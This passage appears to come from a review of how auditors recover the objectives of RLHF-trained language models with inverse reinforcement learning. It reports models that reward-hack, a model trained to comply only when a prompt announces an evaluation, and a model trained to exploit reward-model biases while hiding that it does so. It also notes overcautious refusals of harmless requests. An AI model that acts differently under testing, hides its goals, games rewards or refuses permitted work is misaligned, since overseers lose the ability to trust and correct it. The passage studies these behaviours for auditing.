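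The theoretical argument is that each failure adds a stricter requirement, so fewer rewards satisfy them all. This is true of any added requirement, and it helps only if the true reward still satisfies them all. Responses are random samples, so in some pairs the trained model will have given the more toxic one. The true reward scores that response lower, so a method that requires it to score higher by a wide margin excludes the true reward, however it is scaled.

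The experiments used four models with 135 million to 410 million parameters and 20,000 pairs of real outputs for each. The true reward was a public toxicity classifier. The table shows results for Pythia-410M. AUC is the chance that the learned reward scores a random preferred response above a random rejected one. The last column shows how far the learned reward is from the true one, ignoring differences in scale or by an added constant, so lower is better.

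| Method | AUC | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin IRL | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, using toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

Both failure-aware rows use the maximum-entropy version. The version without labels was the best classifier, but its reward was further from the true reward than ordinary IRL's, although the paper's text describes it as the closest match. Only the versions that used toxicity labels came closer than ordinary IRL, and an auditor who has those labels already knows what to look for.

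Retraining gave a more favourable result. A 360-million-parameter model trained on the failure-aware reward produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% with the ordinary IRL reward and 4% with the true reward. When few pairs in the data contrasted a toxic response with a non-toxic one, every method did worse and the failure-aware one could fall behind.

### Inferring a range of rewards

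In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) represent the ambiguity as a distribution over possible rewards instead of choosing one. Their reward is a weighted sum of features taken from a language model's internal states. They give each weight a bell-shaped starting distribution centred on zero, then use the Bradley–Terry model to update these distributions from comparisons between the trained and base models' outputs. They add the data in five rounds, each starting from the previous round's result.

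The tests covered models from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, mostly on toxicity. With Llama-3.1-8B, the inferred reward picked the trained model's output from a pair 77% of the time, and its AUC for recognising toxic text was 0.92. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 75% and 0.83. On a second task, where the true reward measured helpfulness, they were about 73% and 0.70 for both models, so size helped much less on this vaguer objective.

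Bou and colleagues report the logarithm of the distribution's volume (strictly, of the determinant of its covariance) as evidence that ambiguity shrinks. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, it was −196 after single-round training and −897 after five rounds, while accuracy on pairs was about 76% and 75%. The fall looks large because it adds up over every weight. With one weight for each of the 2,048 dimensions of that model's internal states, the typical weight's standard deviation fell by only about 16%. Dividing the data into rounds cannot reduce ambiguity by itself, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the data arrive together or in batches. Any real reduction has to come from more data, and the rest reflects the approximation.

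The uncertainty can still serve as a warning. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the reward's uncertainty identified the affected outputs with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with at most 0.71 for the average reward and 0.58 for a toxicity classifier. Uncertainty also had a correlation of 0.989 with distance from the training data, largely because of how it is calculated. In a weighted sum, the variance of the reward is the sum of each squared feature times the variance of its weight, so unusual feature values produce high uncertainty. The warning therefore detects unfamiliar text. It would miss a shortcut that ran all through the training data, such as an apology in every non-toxic response, because the shortcut would look familiar.

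Retraining (step 5) is a harder test than measuring accuracy (step 4), because it revealed a fault that the accuracy figures did not. A policy trained on the first-round reward learned to avoid toxicity by writing fragments such as "Edit. And", while policies trained on later rewards stayed fluent and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did.

### Richer rewards and larger models

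Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, studied rewards beyond toxicity. They trained Llama-2-7B on each of five public reward models, then fitted a separate network to distinguish the trained model's response from four responses by the original model. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. In an ablation, increasing the data from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89.

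GPT-4 preferred the responses of policies freshly trained on the inferred reward to those of the original RLHF models 46% to 49% of the time, so the two were similar in quality. Their behaviour was less similar, and in one comparison this training removed only about half of the KL divergence between the starting model and the RLHF model. DPO on the same outputs came slightly closer to the RLHF model on both measures, but IRL also produces a separate reward that an auditor can analyse.

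Beigi and colleagues did this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites the reward model's internal activity as a short list of active features. The reward is a sum of contributions from these features, and the method flags those that contribute unusually much on known examples of reward hacking. For a reward that favoured length, it flagged 22 features, including ones for restating a point and for unnecessary caveats. For an overcautious model, penalising the flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of a hack, so it only works on hacks that someone has already noticed.

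Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, look for problems that nobody has yet identified. Their method is related to IRL but differs in that it takes the reward scores as given and explains them in plain language. A language model reads responses from successive stages of training, focusing on those whose rewards the current explanation predicts worst, and proposes another objective. The method keeps the proposal that most improves the prediction, provided that other models can score responses on it consistently and the scores change smoothly over training.

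In one case study, a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness also made the policy more willing to discuss illegal or unethical acts. The method reported a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 trials, compared with 44.1% when using a hand-written list of 15 objectives and 0% when a language model proposed all the objectives at once. In a small comparison, it found the problem in three of four trials with the full training history, but in only one of four with just the first and last models. The IRL audits use only those two models.

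### Behaviour outside the sample

All these studies measure success against the reward used in training, but the model may have learned something else from that reward. A model trained against toxicity might have learned to avoid certain words, to change the subject or to write text that the classifier would score as non-toxic. On most prompts these habits could produce the same text, and one inferred reward would fit all of them. They would produce different text if, say, the model were asked to translate an insult. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can explain the same policy, and aim only to find one that explains the observed change.

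Knowing a model's goal is not enough to predict what it will do in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and has learned exactly how well each works on its current patients. A succeeds 40% of the time and B 60%, so the AI chooses B. It then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two sets of beliefs about cause and effect are both fully consistent with the original data. Under one, A now succeeds 20% of the time and B 80%, while under the other, A succeeds 80% of the time and B 40%. An observer who knows that the AI wants successful treatments still cannot tell which one it will choose.

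The result has limits, since Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can sometimes rule out a choice. This is easier when the new condition was already common in the original data. An auditor can therefore benefit from sampling widely, including from the conditions in which people will use the model.

Sampling widely helps less if the model behaves differently when observed. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that when a model can detect a test, its answers identify only a class of possible objectives that agree during the test but may differ elsewhere. To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to comply fully when the prompt announced an evaluation and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit. Because the model was deliberately trained to do this, the demonstration does not show how often the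 problem arises on its own.

More data can therefore make an auditor using IRL more confident in the wrong conclusion. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests 99% of the time in tests and 70% in ordinary use. Ten thousand test responses would yield a reward that strongly favours refusal, and a Bayesian audit would show little uncertainty about it, because requests in ordinary use look much like those in the tests. Records of ordinary use would reveal the difference, if the auditor can get them.

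*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models and not to reveal that it was doing so. They then asked separate teams to find the hidden objective using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and the training data. Several teams succeeded, but they relied heavily on the training data, and the team without access to it failed. None of the IRL audits described here was tested blind in this way.
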